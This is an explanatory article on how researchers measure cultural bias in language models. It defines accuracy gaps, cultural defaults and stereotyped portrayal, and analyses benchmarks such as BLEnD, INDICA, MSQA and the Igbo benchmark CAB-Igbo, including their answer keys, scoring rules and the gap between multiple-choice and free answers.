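# Measuring cultural bias in language models: knowledge, judgement and open generation

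## What cultural bias means and three ways to test for it

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large collection of text to answer or continue whatever a user types. Cultural bias in a language model is a systematic difference in how often it mentions different cultures, or in how well or fairly it treats them. People in most countries now use these models, yet most of the text behind them is English and Western, as Nejadgholi, Kianpour and colleagues point out in *Defining Cultural Capabilities for AI Evaluation* (2026). Researchers look for the effects of this imbalance with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of prompts with a rule for scoring the replies.

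The word "culture" has no agreed meaning in this literature. *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (Adilazuarda, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) surveyed more than 90 papers and found none that defined it explicitly. *Culturally Aware and Adapted NLP* (Liu, Gurevych and Korhonen, 2024) offers a working definition of culture as the ideas, language and social practices that people in a society share, and that change as those people interact. This definition covers both wedding menus and opinions about divorce, and researchers ask models about both.

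Tests for cultural bias grew out of older tests for gender and racial stereotypes. Researchers checked whether translation software made a doctor male when the original text didn't state the doctor's sex. They also wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the social group mentioned, to see whether a model rated the stereotyped version as more likely. Others later extended the method to other countries, and one collection of stereotypes covers 178 countries. But as Adilazuarda and colleagues observe, studies of gender and race mostly examine how a model stereotypes a group and seldom examine the group's own culture. A pair of sentences can show that a model links a nationality with crime, but not whether it can describe what people in that country eat for breakfast. The older tests also took their categories largely from Western debates about diversity, so they hardly covered caste,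 which matters a great deal in India.

### Three meanings of the term

Papers on the subject use "cultural bias" for at least three faults. A model may have an accuracy gap, getting more wrong about some cultures than others. It may lean towards one culture when the user has named none. Or it may portray a culture falsely or as a stereotype.

A model can have one of these biases without the others, as an invented example shows. A researcher asks three models 100 questions about daily life in Italy and 100 about Peru, then has each write 100 stories about a family dinner, without naming a country in the prompt. Model A gets 90 of the Italian questions right and only 60 of the Peruvian ones, but it sets half its dinners in each country, and its Peruvian families are as varied as its Italian ones. Model B scores 90 on both sets of questions, but sets 95 of its dinners in Italy. Model C also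 scores 90 on both and divides its dinners evenly, but nearly every Peruvian family in its stories is poor and keeps llamas. A benchmark made only of factual questions would detect the bias in Model A but not in the other two.

*Common to Whom?* (Madhusudan, More and colleagues, 2026) reports on models that behave much like Model B. The researchers built a benchmark called INDICA from the answers of people in five regions of India and gave it to eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the question named the region, accuracy was between 49% and 54% for every region, with half marks for partly correct answers. When the researchers removed the region and offered the regions' different answers as options, every model favoured Central and North India. The models chose Central Indian answers between 1.25 and 1.46 times as often as they would have if they favoured no region,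 and West Indian answers only about 0.73 times as often. Measuring only accuracy by region would therefore have shown almost no bias. That accuracy was even but low, as at most 21% of any model's answers were fully correct. The evidence that the models favour some regions comes from 79 questions, with five respondents per region.

A model can misrepresent a culture even when all its facts are right. Nejadgholi and colleagues give the example "Japanese workplaces value formality". This is accurate as a generalisation, but it becomes a stereotype when a model presents it as a rule for every office, region and generation. Single words can have a similar effect. *Culture-Gen*, a 2024 study cited in *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate* (2026), found that models attach "traditional" to non-Western cultures far more often than to Western ones.

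Papers differ in the terms they use and what they mean by them. In *Mitigating Cultural Bias in LLMs via Multi-Agent Cultural Debate*, "cultural bias" mainly means a lean towards the West, including when the prompt specifies a non-Western setting. In *DiSCo*, Arora, Saraogi and colleagues (2026) use "cultural preference bias" for a tendency to favour some equally valid answers over others. They distinguish this from errors of factual recall and from mismatches between a model's opinions and national surveys.

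### One wedding meal, three tests

Take the wazwan, the many-course banquet at a Kashmiri wedding. A researcher could put it to a model in three quite different ways.

A knowledge question is about a culture's facts or everyday practices, and the scorer marks the response against an answer key, the list of answers that count as correct. One example is "How do guests at a wedding banquet in Kashmir usually eat?" The options might be from separate plates at a table, in groups of four from one large platter, in pairs from a banana leaf, or standing at a buffet. The key is the shared platter. Any other choice is an error, but some errors are more informative than others. A writer in the newspaper Greater Kashmir contrasts the Kashmiri platter with the receptions of a childhood in Kerala, at the other end of India, where each guest sits on a chair with a separate plate. A model that picks separate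 plates may be giving an answer that is correct for another region. The researcher can also drop the options and let the model reply in its own words, but someone must then decide whether "they all share a big copper dish" is close enough to the key.

A norm judgement is a model's verdict on whether an action is acceptable in a stated cultural setting. The prompt might read: "Four guests share a platter at a wedding in Kashmir. One finishes early, gets up and leaves while the others are still eating. Is this acceptable?" According to Asia Media Centre's *The intricacies of Kashmiri Wazwan*, diners begin and finish together, which suggests the answer "no". But a common practice isn't always a rule, and a host might excuse a guest who has to leave early, so whoever writes the answer key has to check with people who know the custom. A model makes an error when its verdict contradicts the key,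 either by condemning what local people accept or by accepting what they condemn. Researchers need to include both acceptable and unacceptable actions, because a model that disapproves of everything would get a perfect score if all the actions were unacceptable.

In open generation, the model writes free text with no answer options, such as "a short story about a wedding dinner in Kashmir". No answer key can cover every possible story, but a reader can pick out the culturally specific items, meaning words or phrases that belong to a particular culture, and check whether they belong to this one and whether the story uses them properly. Sahapedia's *Wazwan* describes the gushtaba, a meatball of 200 to 400 grams that ends the meal and that the eldest diner divides among the group. A story in which a small boy gets a gushtaba to himself as a starter therefore contains several mistakes. Portrayal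 errors are harder to mark because they may show up only across many stories, for example if every bride is shy and every uncle is stern. It is also unclear how to mark a story that contains no false statements but is so bland that it could take place anywhere.

If the researcher deletes "in Kashmir" from the story prompt, the test measures the model's cultural default, the culture it writes about when the prompt names none. No single wedding is an error any more, so the researcher can only find the default by counting the cultures that appear across many stories.

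Free text also costs more to score. Researchers either pay people to grade it or use a model judge, a language model that grades another model's text. Madhusudan and colleagues needed more than 390,000 grades for short free-text answers and used Gemini 3 Flash as the judge. On a sample of 200 answers, its grades matched those of two human graders 87% to 88% of the time, while the two humans agreed with each other 97% of the time.

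### Proxies for culture

All the prompts above use the word "Kashmir" to stand for a way of life. Every test needs a proxy like this, because researchers cannot measure culture directly but can sort replies by country or language. Adilazuarda and colleagues surveyed 90 papers and divided proxies into demographic ones, which pick out a group of people, and semantic ones, which pick out a topic such as food or etiquette. The wazwan questions use one of each. Of the surveyed papers, 37 used a geographical region as the proxy and 35 used language. Two years later, *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026) described much the same habits.

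Each stand-in loses something:

- **Country** is the easiest to collect data for, though people within one country often disagree about what is normal.
- **Language** lets a researcher ask the same question in Arabic and in English and compare the replies, but Spanish serves Madrid and Lima equally well.
- **Names** work by substitution, with an Arab name in place of a Western one and the rest of the sentence untouched. They signal a background without settling a person's religion, class or home.
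- **Survey answers** let a researcher compare a model's stated values with those of real populations. They record what people told an interviewer, which may not be how they live.

More seriously, an answer key nearly always leaves out people's own account of why they do something. Anthropologists call a description thick if it includes that account, and thin if it is only an outsider's report that people of a certain kind do a certain thing. For example, an answer key can record that people share a platter in "groups of four", but not what sharing it means to them.

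### What a guess scores

A model that guesses blindly on a four-option test will get a quarter of the questions right, so a score of 25%, called the chance score, is consistent with no knowledge. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions about one culture and guesses at the other 40. Its expected score is 60 + (40 × 0.25) = 70. Without the options, a blind guess has almost no chance of matching the answer key, so the same model scores about 60.

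Guessing also shrinks the measured differences between cultures. If the model knows 20 answers out of 100 about a second culture, it scores 20 + (80 × 0.25) = 40 when each question has four options. A 40-point gap in knowledge between the two cultures then appears as a 30-point gap in scores.

Real guesses are rarely blind, either. *CulturalBench* (Chiu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) tested a program that ignores the question and picks the option measured as closest in meaning to the country's name. It scored 40.4% on four-option questions, where blind guessing would score 25%. The paper therefore introduced a harder version, in which a model judges each option true or false separately and earns the point only if all four judgements are right. This lowers the chance score to 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. OpenAI's o1, the best model tested, scored 89.6% on the easier version and about 61% on the harder one,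 while people scored 92.4% on both. Blind guessing cannot explain a drop that large. If o1 had known the answers to 86% of the questions and guessed blindly at the rest, it would have scored about 90% and 87%. More likely, it had enough partial knowledge to pick the best of four options but not to judge each one alone. *MyCulture* (2025), a benchmark on Malaysia, reduces the probability of guessing correctly to 0.0017 in its hardest format.

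Tests of whether a model favours some cultures need a different baseline, because no option is wrong. Arora and colleagues offered six models everyday choices drawn from 12 cultures, so an even share would be about 8% each. The British and American options together made up roughly 35% of the models' choices, about double their even share. But using an even share as the baseline is a decision about what fairness requires. The 12 cultures include both China and the Indian state of Assam, so someone who thought a model's choices should follow population would set very different baselines for the two.

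### Whether a score means what it seems to

Reliability is how far a score stays the same when irrelevant details change, such as the wording of a prompt or the order of the options. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) gave opinion-survey questions to five models, including GPT-4o, and found that reversing the order of the answer options often changed the replies by more than countries typically differ from one another. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) placed models on a chart of national values and then changed the tone of the prompt. Mistral-7B moved 2.4 units, which is comparable to the distance between actual countries. But a steady score is not enough. Qwen2.5-3B hardly moved, but its position lay off the top of the chart, so its consistency did little to show that its answers resembled any country's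 values.

Construct validity is how far a test measures what its name claims. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks of all kinds and found that only 53% of the papers offered evidence of it. NormAd, a benchmark of stories about etiquette, has a problem with construct validity. Its "neutral" label means that a given rule does not apply to the story, but the prompt asks only whether the conduct is acceptable. *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* (Singh, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single reply therefore mixes two decisions, whether the rule applies and whether the conduct is acceptable.

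Convergent validity is agreement between different tests that are meant to measure the same thing. A model that does better than other models on one such test should also do better on the other, though its scores need not be equal, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains with two mathematics benchmarks. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) reports that 18 open models tested on their knowledge of mythology averaged 0.67 accuracy when choosing an answer and 0.26 when writing one. Those averages don't show whether the same models did best both times. Agreement can also mislead, since a strong model tends to do well at everything. If two cultural benchmarks agree with each other no better than either agrees with a mathematics test, they may both be measuring general ability.

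## Everyday knowledge questions: BLEnD

BLEnD is a benchmark that tests knowledge of daily life in 16 countries and regions, such as what people eat as a snack or when they leave work. Myung, Lee and colleagues (2024) designed it to cover things that nearly everyone in a place knows but hardly anyone writes down, so Wikipedia and similar sources contain little about them. They measured bias as the difference in accuracy between places.

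### How people wrote the questions and answers

The 16 places are 13 countries and three regions: West Java in Indonesia, Assam in India and Northern Nigeria. At least two people from each place wrote 10 to 15 questions on each of six topics: food, sport, family, education, holidays and leisure, and work. The researchers told them not to write yes-or-no questions and to avoid textbook facts and stereotypes. The researchers then removed duplicates and any question that made sense for only one country. This left 500 templates, such as "What is a common snack for preschool kids in your country?"

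BLEnD uses every question template for every place, filling in the place's name. Native speakers translated the questions into 12 languages besides English. The dataset has 500 English questions about each of the 16 places, and the same 500 in the local language for the 14 places outside the United States and Britain, for a total of 15,000. Because the questions are the same everywhere, researchers can compare a model's score on Greece with its score on Ethiopia.

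Five local people answered each question in their own language, giving up to three short answers without using search engines or chatbots. The researchers found respondents for eight countries on Prolific, a website that recruits people for studies, and divided the questions among 40 to 119 people per country. Prolific had too few people from the other eight places, among them Ethiopia and Northern Nigeria, so the researchers recruited five people directly for each. Respondents had to have spent more than half their lives in the place, but three of the five for North Korea had not. One or two reviewers per place then deleted answers that made no sense, merged variants such as "go to bed" and "sleep", and counted how many people had given each answer.

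### One question from wording to score

One of the questions is "What street food do people from the US like to eat?" Four American respondents named hot dogs, one named hamburgers and one named tacos, so the answer key has three answers.

In the short-answer version, the researchers give a model this question twice, once plainly and once with an instruction to play a local person explaining the culture to a foreigner. A program reduces the words to their base forms, so that "hot dog" matches "hot dogs", and marks the reply correct if it contains any answer in the key. "Tacos" gets the same mark as "hot dogs", even though only one respondent gave that answer. "Pretzels" is marked wrong because it isn't in the key, although carts in New York sell them. A reply of "pretzels, pizza or hot dogs" would be marked correct because it contains "hot dogs". If a model answers "hot dogs" to one prompt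 and "pretzels" to the other, it gets half a mark for the question.

A model's score for a place is the percentage of questions it gets right, averaged over the two prompts. The program ignores questions that three or more respondents could not answer. One is the question about the most popular indoor sport in Ethiopia, to which three people answered "I don't know" and one answered boxing. *Speak vs. Know* (2026), for example, still uses the matching rule.

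The multiple-choice version accepts only the most popular answer, hot dogs in this example. Each of the three wrong options must be an answer that at least two people gave in another place. South Korea's stir-fried rice cakes and Azerbaijan's döner kebab would both qualify. All five Mexican respondents named tacos, but tacos would not qualify because one American named them too. The researchers used GPT-4 to catch wrong options that meant the same as a local answer.

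A program then made a separate item from every possible set of three wrong options, so a question with five wrong options would produce ten items. This turned a few hundred questions into 37,557 multiple-choice items, all in English. The method also distorts the mix of topics. Holidays and leisure account for 18% of the short-answer questions about each place (92 of 500) but 58% of the multiple-choice items about Iran (2,135 of 3,699), so a model's multiple-choice score on Iran depends mostly on that topic.

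### Results for the models of 2024

Myung and colleagues tested 16 models, including GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1. When asked in each place's own language, the models averaged 79% on questions about the United States, 69% on Spain, 51% on Iran, 42% on North Korea, 21% on Northern Nigeria and 12% on Ethiopia. GPT-4, which they rank best, scored as follows on the short-answer questions.

| Place | Local language | Score in local language | Score in English |
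|---|---|---|---|
| United States | English | 83% | 83% |
| South Korea | Korean | 81% | 70% |
| Spain | Spanish | 79% | 68% |
| Iran | Persian | 73% | 65% |
| Azerbaijan | Azerbaijani | 62% | 65% |
| West Java | Sundanese | 56% | 56% |
| North Korea | Korean | 49% | 47% |
| Northern Nigeria | Hausa | 46% | 38% |
| Ethiopia | Amharic | 26% | 46% |

The widest gap, 57 points between the United States and Ethiopia, is partly due to language skill. When asked about Ethiopia in English, GPT-4 gained 20 points, and the gap shrank to 37. On average, the 16 models did better in the local language when it has plenty of text online, as Spanish and Chinese do, and better in English when the local language has little, as with Azerbaijani, Sundanese and Amharic. Hausa also has little text online, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus both did better in Hausa than in English.

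North and South Korea make a cleaner comparison because the questions about both were in Korean. GPT-4 still scored 32 points lower on North Korea. Reviewers read a sample of its wrong answers about North Korea and found that 18% contained words used only in the South, so vocabulary may explain some of the gap. More often, the wrong answers described South Korean life.

The wrong answers also contained stereotypes. For West Java, GPT-4 kept answering questions about food with seblak, a famous local dish, whatever the occasion. The reviewers judged 48% of the wrong answers they read about Ethiopia to be stereotypical. The model also made up a player when asked for the most famous basketball player in Azerbaijan. Stereotyped and invented answers earn zero, the same score as "I don't know".

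Scores were higher on the multiple-choice version, but the pattern across places was nearly the same. In English, the 16 places' average scores on the two versions had a correlation of 0.98, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship.

### Knowledge testing in 2026

In *SemEval-2026 Task 7*, Ousidhoum, Myung and colleagues (2026) extended BLEnD to 17 more combinations of language and place, including Basque, Irish and Moroccan Arabic, and ran a competition on it. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which they tested for comparison, averaged 59.5% on the new short-answer questions and 92.7% on the new multiple-choice ones, partly because choosing an answer is easier than producing one. Its short-answer scores ranged from 85% for Singapore in English to 31% for Morocco in Arabic. Language mattered in much the same way as in 2024. GPT-4.1 did better on France in French (79%) than in English (67%), but worse on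 Ireland in Irish (41%) than in English (60%).

The original questions had become hard to use because their answers had been public since 2024. One team combined GPT-5.2 with a search through a database of cultural information. Its system scored 100% on the old questions about China in Chinese and 98% on those about Ethiopia in Amharic, where GPT-4.1 scored 35%. On the new questions, the system and GPT-4.1 both averaged 59.5%. The organisers suspect that some newer models were trained on the published benchmark. Retrieving the published answers from a database would have the same effect. A score of 100% is implausible for a system that has not seen the answer key, because the key depends on what five particular people happened to think of.

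The benchmark *MSQA* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) avoids keys of this kind by allowing only questions with a single answer that a source can confirm and that will not change over time. Native speakers wrote its 1,064 questions in 11 languages, using local material such as dictionaries, official websites and folklore collections. The questions cover history, beliefs, customs, expressions and cultural products, and a model must answer in its own words. An audit found direct evidence in English for only 43 of the 913 non-English questions.

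In July 2026 Chen and colleagues reported results from asking 21 models every question five times. Gemini 3.1 Pro was correct 67.9% of the time, GPT-5.5 55.1%, DeepSeek-V4-Pro 50.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 39.5%. Claude's figure is low largely because it declined to answer 39% of the time. When it answered, it was right 64.5% of the time, against 56.1% for GPT-5.5. For someone asking about a local mourning custom, a model that declines to answer may be more useful than one that guesses. Most of the models were overconfident. When they reported more than 90% confidence, they were right between 20% and 50% of the time.

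Two features of the test may have helped Gemini. First, Gemini 3.1 Pro also graded all the replies, although it only checked them against a reference answer, which leaves limited room for favouritism. Second, the researchers tried out the questions on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Doubao, reviewed any that these models usually got right, and rewrote or replaced some of those. This could have made the final set harder for newer models from the same families than for Gemini. It also tilted the set towards questions that are hard for models, so 67.9% is not an estimate of how much Gemini knows about the world's cultures.

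MSQA has different questions in each language, so a low score in Japanese may only mean that the Japanese questions were harder, as Chen and colleagues say they were. Comparing two models on the same questions is safer. The score combines the share of all questions that a model answered correctly with the share it answered correctly among those it attempted. On this measure, a version of Doubao, from the Chinese company ByteDance, scored 56 in Chinese and 28 in Japanese, while GPT-5.5 scored 45 and 48. The models differ in which cultures they handle well, and a single overall ranking does not show this.

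### Faults in the BLEnD key

The street-food question has a different problem in Algeria, where the Arabic translation is about popular or traditional dishes. Respondents therefore named couscous, chakhchoukha and rishta, which most people would not call street food. A model that is given the English version and names something Algerians buy from a stall is likely to be marked wrong. In Northern Nigeria, a question about popular weekend activities for a family with a child became, in Hausa, a question about the housework that children like best, and the key lists sweeping and washing. Mistranslations like this lower a model's score in English but not in Hausa, which may partly explain why GPT-4 did better in Hausa.

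Using the same templates everywhere also produces questions that don't fit some places. Critics have objected that BLEnD asks about Thanksgiving and Halloween in Northern Nigeria, where they say people observe neither. Northern Nigerian respondents answered "I don't know" more often than those from any other place. On average, 1.9 of the five people asked each question said so, and 2.5 did for questions on holidays and leisure. The South Korean average over all topics was 0.4. The multiple-choice version drops any question that a respondent anywhere called inapplicable. The short-answer version can keep a question if three of the five people offer an answer, even if they know the holiday only from television.

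The answer keys also differ in length. The American key averages 4.4 different answers per question and the Ethiopian key 2.6, so a model has more ways to be right about the United States. But this cannot explain most of the gap, because GPT-4 scored 81% on the South Korean key, which has only 2.8 answers per question, and 49% on the key for Assam, which has 4.7.

The scoring program makes mistakes too, especially in languages whose words take many forms. In the 2026 competition, one team asked people to mark its Persian answers, and they gave it a score 18 points higher than the program had. That error is larger than many of the score differences between places.

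### Disagreement within a country

Perfect translation and scoring would not settle whose habits the answer key describes. On average, 3.2 of the five respondents to a BLEnD question gave the most common answer, and in Northern Nigeria only 2.8 did. A sixth local person would therefore probably not score 100% either.

The Indian benchmark INDICA measures how much of this disagreement is regional. Madhusudan and colleagues put 611 questions to their respondents and accepted an answer for a region only if at least four of its five respondents agreed. They kept the 515 questions for which at least one region had an accepted answer. All five regions had an accepted answer for 132 questions, and all five gave the same answer to 52 of those (39.4%). This figure depends on a strict definition of agreement, under which "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers to a question about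 fabrics for celebrations. Other differences were clearer. South Indians named the bull-taming sport jallikattu as a harvest festival game, while Central Indians named kite flying.

A national answer key depends on which regions its respondents come from. Asked for the most common gift to new parents, people in North India said jewellery, those in the South said bangles, those in the East and West said clothes, and those in Central India said jewellery and sweets. If a researcher used BLEnD's method for India as a whole, with one respondent from each region, the short-answer key would accept all four gifts. A model that gave only the northern answer, jewellery, would get full marks, even though that answer would mislead a user in Chennai, in the South. In the multiple-choice version, jewellery and clothes would tie for the most votes, and bangles could never be the right option.

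If all five respondents came from West India instead, the key would contain only clothes, and "jewellery" would be marked wrong. Myung and colleagues acknowledge that their respondents sometimes came from one locality, so this can happen in practice. Even if the five were chosen at random, there would be about a 33% chance (0.8⁵) of missing a custom that a fifth of the population follows.

BLEnD covers both Indonesia and West Java, an Indonesian province with nearly 50 million people. In English, GPT-4 scored 70% on Indonesia and 56% on West Java. The gap is not purely regional, because different people supplied the two answer keys, but readers could not have inferred it from the Indonesian score alone.

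### Six problems and a defence

Anthropologists have long objected to treating a culture as a list of traits. AlKhamissi, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Hire Your Anthropologist! Rethinking Culture Benchmarks Through an Anthropological Lens*, apply the objection to 20 benchmarks and describe six problems:

- Many benchmarks draw on Reddit, X or Wikipedia, whose users are more Western, urban and male than the world's population.
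- Some treat a country as a single culture and so ignore its ethnic, linguistic and religious differences.
- A few annotators stand for a whole people, whatever their class, generation or religion.
- Questions about morality allow only a rating or a choice between two options.
- Researchers take the majority's answer as the truth and discard disagreement as noise.
- Questions leave out the history and circumstances that decide what an action means.

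The paper finds platform bias, reliance on countries and unrepresentative annotators in BLEnD, but not the other three problems. Platform bias fits BLEnD loosely, since researchers collected the answers by asking people, not from social media. The criticism of the annotators is better supported. More than half the respondents for China had a master's degree or a doctorate, and fewer than 2% had lived in China all their lives. All five respondents for Ethiopia were men, and all five for Assam were women. The paper arguably understates BLEnD's problem with disagreement among respondents. The short-answer version accepts minority answers, but the multiple-choice version treats the most popular answer as the only correct one.

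AlKhamissi and colleagues argue from anthropological theory and do not measure how far any of the six problems changes a model's score, so country-level keys can still be defended as a first approximation. Ousidhoum and colleagues concede that culture is wider than a national boundary, but say they needed a unit for which they could recruit people and collect answers at scale. Smaller units would not end the disagreement. In East India, four of the five respondents agreed on only 276 of INDICA's 515 questions. Where two Indian regions both had an answer, they agreed on 60% to 68% of questions, depending on the pair. AlKhamissi and colleagues also accept that the nation can be a useful category, provided researchers treat it as one layer among several.

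The defence works for large differences, because faults in the key are unlikely to account for all of the 37 points between GPT-4's scores on the United States and Ethiopia in English. It doesn't work for small ones, such as GPT-4's 68% on Spain and 69% on Greece. AlKhamissi and colleagues recommend that benchmarks preserve disagreement. BLEnD's files include the number of votes for each answer, which a scorer could use to give "hot dogs" more credit than "tacos".

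Even with a better answer key, these benchmarks would still be open to the complaint that they reduce culture to trivia. A model might correctly answer that people in West India give clothes to new parents and still fail to flag a particular gift that would embarrass them. Chen and colleagues accept part of this complaint, calling factual knowledge necessary but not sufficient for cultural competence. Their own benchmark is more open to it than BLEnD is, because each question must have a single, unchanging answer, which excludes most habits, since these vary from person to person and change over time. AlKhamissi and colleagues would prefer tests in which a model has to act in a realistic situation where norms conflict. Short of that, researchers can at least choose facts that matter in use, as TALES did by building questions from the errors models had made in stories.

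## The same question with and without answer options: the Igbo benchmark

Models score higher on BLEnD when they choose from a list than when they write an answer, but its two versions contain different mixes of questions. Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem in *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* by asking every question both ways. Their benchmark, CAB-Igbo, covers the culture of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria whose language has roughly 30 million speakers. It shows how much a model's measured accuracy on Igbo culture depends on the form of the question, but it can't show an accuracy gap between cultures because it covers only one.

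### Two versions of each question

Native speakers from two Igbo states, Imo and Ebonyi, wrote the 296 questions from community sources rather than web pages. Nearly half are about food or festivals, and the rest cover kinship, proverbs, etiquette and funerals. Native speakers then reviewed every question, and the team rewrote or dropped any that the reviewers could not agree on.

One question asks how a family interprets a kola nut that breaks into exactly five lobes. In the multiple-choice version, the model gets four interpretations and returns a letter. In the open-ended version, it must explain the answer in two to four sentences without the options. The researchers ran both versions in three language settings: all in English, all in Igbo, and with an English instruction before an Igbo question.

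Each of the 888 wrong options represents one of four kinds of misunderstanding. 292 are Western defaults, which read an Igbo custom through Western assumptions such as individualism. Another 256 describe the surface of a custom but miss its meaning. A further 174 substitute a custom of the Yoruba or Hausa, two other Nigerian peoples, and the remaining 166 are generalisations about Africa as a whole. For example, one proverb is about sharing resources first among the extended family and then within the nuclear family. The Western default option for this proverb is a rule that everyone must get a strictly equal portion "to promote absolute egalitarianism".

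A model that picks this option has probably applied a Western assumption, so the error is more informative than an ordinary wrong answer. But someone who had never heard the proverb could also reject the option, because few traditional proverbs promote absolute egalitarianism. The questions average nearly one Western default each, so anyone who can spot them raises their chance of guessing correctly from one in four to about one in three.

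### A gap of more than 80 points

Uzor and colleagues tested eight models. For 59 questions, a fifth of the benchmark, a linguist who is a native Igbo speaker gave the free answers separate scores from 0 to 2 for accuracy, richness, language quality and fit to the situation.

GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI, chose the right option 89.9% of the time, but only 6 of its 177 answers without options (3.4%) were fully accurate. The first figure covers all 296 questions in the benchmark and includes runs in which the model played a persona, such as a professor or a widow, while the second covers 59 questions without personas. The gap is also wide when the questions are matched. On the same 59 questions, GPT-4o mini scored 87.0% with options and 2.3% without, and Gemini 2.0 Flash, the best of the eight models, scored 97.2% and 26.0%.

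The researchers conclude that answer options reward pattern matching, because a model can pick the option that looks right without knowing the custom. Their English results support this. Seven of the eight models scored above 96% on the English multiple-choice questions, including two small Llama models with 8 billion parameters. One, Llama 3 8B Lite, earned a single point for accuracy across its 59 free answers in English. If a small model can hardly ever explain a custom but nearly always finds it in a list, the wrong options are probably easy to eliminate. Reordering the options also lowered four models' scores by a statistically significant amount.

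A more direct check would be to show models the options without the question. Uzor and colleagues don't report doing this, although Chiu and colleagues had already beaten blind guessing on CulturalBench with a program that ignored the questions.

### Other explanations for the gap

The free version requires more than the multiple-choice version. A model might know what five lobes mean but explain it poorly, and the linguist had to give the lower mark when in doubt. Weak explanations were probably not the main problem, though, because many answers would then have earned the middle mark for partial accuracy, and hardly any did. GPT-OSS 120B averaged 0.074 out of 2 for accuracy, which is 13 points over 177 answers. Its six fully accurate answers account for 12 of those points, so one answer got the middle mark and the other 170 got zero.

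That pattern also raises doubts about the grading. The linguist gave each of the 1,415 answers the same mark for richness as for accuracy. Uzor and colleagues reasonably argue that a false answer cannot be rich, but this doesn't explain why no accurate answer was marked as merely basic. With only one grader, we can't tell how much of the low score is due to strict marking.

The gap between multiple-choice and free answers is real, but its size depends heavily on the grader. The researchers also had Gemini 2.0 Flash grade the other models' answers, and its scores were much higher. It gave GPT-4o mini an average of 0.672 out of 2 for accuracy, about a third of the maximum. Even then, GPT-4o mini's free answers scored more than 50 percentage points below its multiple-choice answers.

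Some of the free questions are also faulty. One asks "which of the following criteria" defines a good death, and no criteria follow.

Another problem was the limit on tokens, which are words or parts of words. The GPT-OSS models use tokens on reasoning before they answer, so they can reach the limit without giving an answer. With a limit of 300 tokens, GPT-OSS 120B gave empty replies to 5,640 of the 19,536 multiple-choice prompts. The researchers repeated those prompts with a limit of 4,000 and got an answer every time. They could not do the same for the smaller GPT-OSS 20B, so 60% of its multiple-choice replies count as wrong only because they are blank.

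The free answers had a limit of 500 tokens, and a blank answer scores zero on everything. Blanks can't explain the 3.4%, because GPT-OSS 120B averaged 1.938 out of 2 for language quality, so at most five of its 177 answers were blank. The limit may still have cut its reasoning short, but GPT-4o mini doesn't reason in this way before answering and has much the same gap.

The models are also old. GPT-4o mini dates from 2024 and GPT-OSS 120B from 2025. In 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered about two-thirds of Chen and colleagues' questions correctly without options, but those questions ask for a single fact, not an explanation. Nobody has published CAB-Igbo results for models of Gemini 3.1 Pro's generation.

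Uzor and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the models have not learned Igbo culture in any language. Gemini 2.0 Flash's average accuracy was 0.237 in English but 0.780 when both the instruction and the question were in Igbo. It had evidently learned things that did not show up in its answers to the English questions.

### Three designs that change less

Explaining a custom differs from choosing an option in several ways. Chiu and colleagues kept the options but had models judge each one separately. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded*, the study of mythology in 18 open models, required only a name as the answer. In *Recognized but Not Produced*, Pardasani and Singh (2026) had models use a word for a relative in a short message. The table gives one model from each study.

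| Study | Model | Score when choosing | Score on the harder task | What the harder task requires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu and colleagues | GPT-4o | 89% | 62% | Judging four options separately, all correctly |
| *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* | Gemma 4 31B | 95% | 43% | Writing one name |
| Pardasani and Singh | GPT-OSS 120B | 91% | 36% | Using the right term in a message |
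| Uzor and colleagues | GPT-4o mini | 87% | 2% | Explaining a custom in two to four sentences |

#### Judging each option alone

One CulturalBench question asks what Singaporeans often add to the end of a sentence to show exasperation: "yah", "yo", "eh" or "leh". In the harder version, the model replies "true" or "false" to each option separately and must get all four right, so the chance score is 6.25%. A model that always replied "false" would be right about three of these four options but would earn no credit.

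The rule also magnifies small error rates. If GPT-4o judged 88.6% of the options correctly and its errors were independent, it would get all four right on about 62% of questions, which is what it scored. Its accuracy on single judgements may therefore be close to its multiple-choice accuracy of 88.8%. But the rule only slightly lowers the scores of people who know the answers. Humans scored 92.6% on the harder version, which under the same assumption takes about 98% accuracy on each judgement, so GPT-4o's knowledge was less reliable than its multiple-choice score suggested.

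GPT-4o scored about 20 points lower on questions with more than one correct answer than on questions with a single answer, while people scored only about 2 points lower. For example, both chopsticks and spoons may count as correct when a question asks which utensils Chinese people use every day.

Newer models also do worse when they cannot compare options. *CulturalMenuBench* (Zeng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested models on pictures, recipes and names of dishes. GPT-5.5 scored 95.4% with four options and 81.4% on yes-or-no questions, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 96.2% and 72.5%. The true drop is probably larger, because a blind guess is right half the time on a yes-or-no question. After a standard correction for guessing, GPT-5.5 falls from 94% to 63% and Claude Opus 4.6 from 95% to 45%. In *Macaron* (2026), many open models scored 50% to 55% on true-or-false questions about culture, close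 to the 50% expected from guessing.

Options don't make every test easy, though. When Zeng and colleagues had models assign dishes to one of four Chinese regional cuisines, the leading models scored 56% at most. Four similar cuisines are harder to tell apart than an Igbo proverb and a slogan about egalitarianism, so a multiple-choice score depends heavily on how similar the wrong options are to the right one.

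#### Writing a single name

The mythology study covers 27 roles, such as the supreme sky god, in each of ten mythologies. In the selection task, a model sees the ten names that fill one role and picks the one from the mythology in the question, so the chance score is 10%. In the free version, it writes only the name, with no explanation, so the main objection to CAB-Igbo does not apply. The 18 models still averaged 0.67 for selecting and 0.26 for writing, a gap of 41 points.

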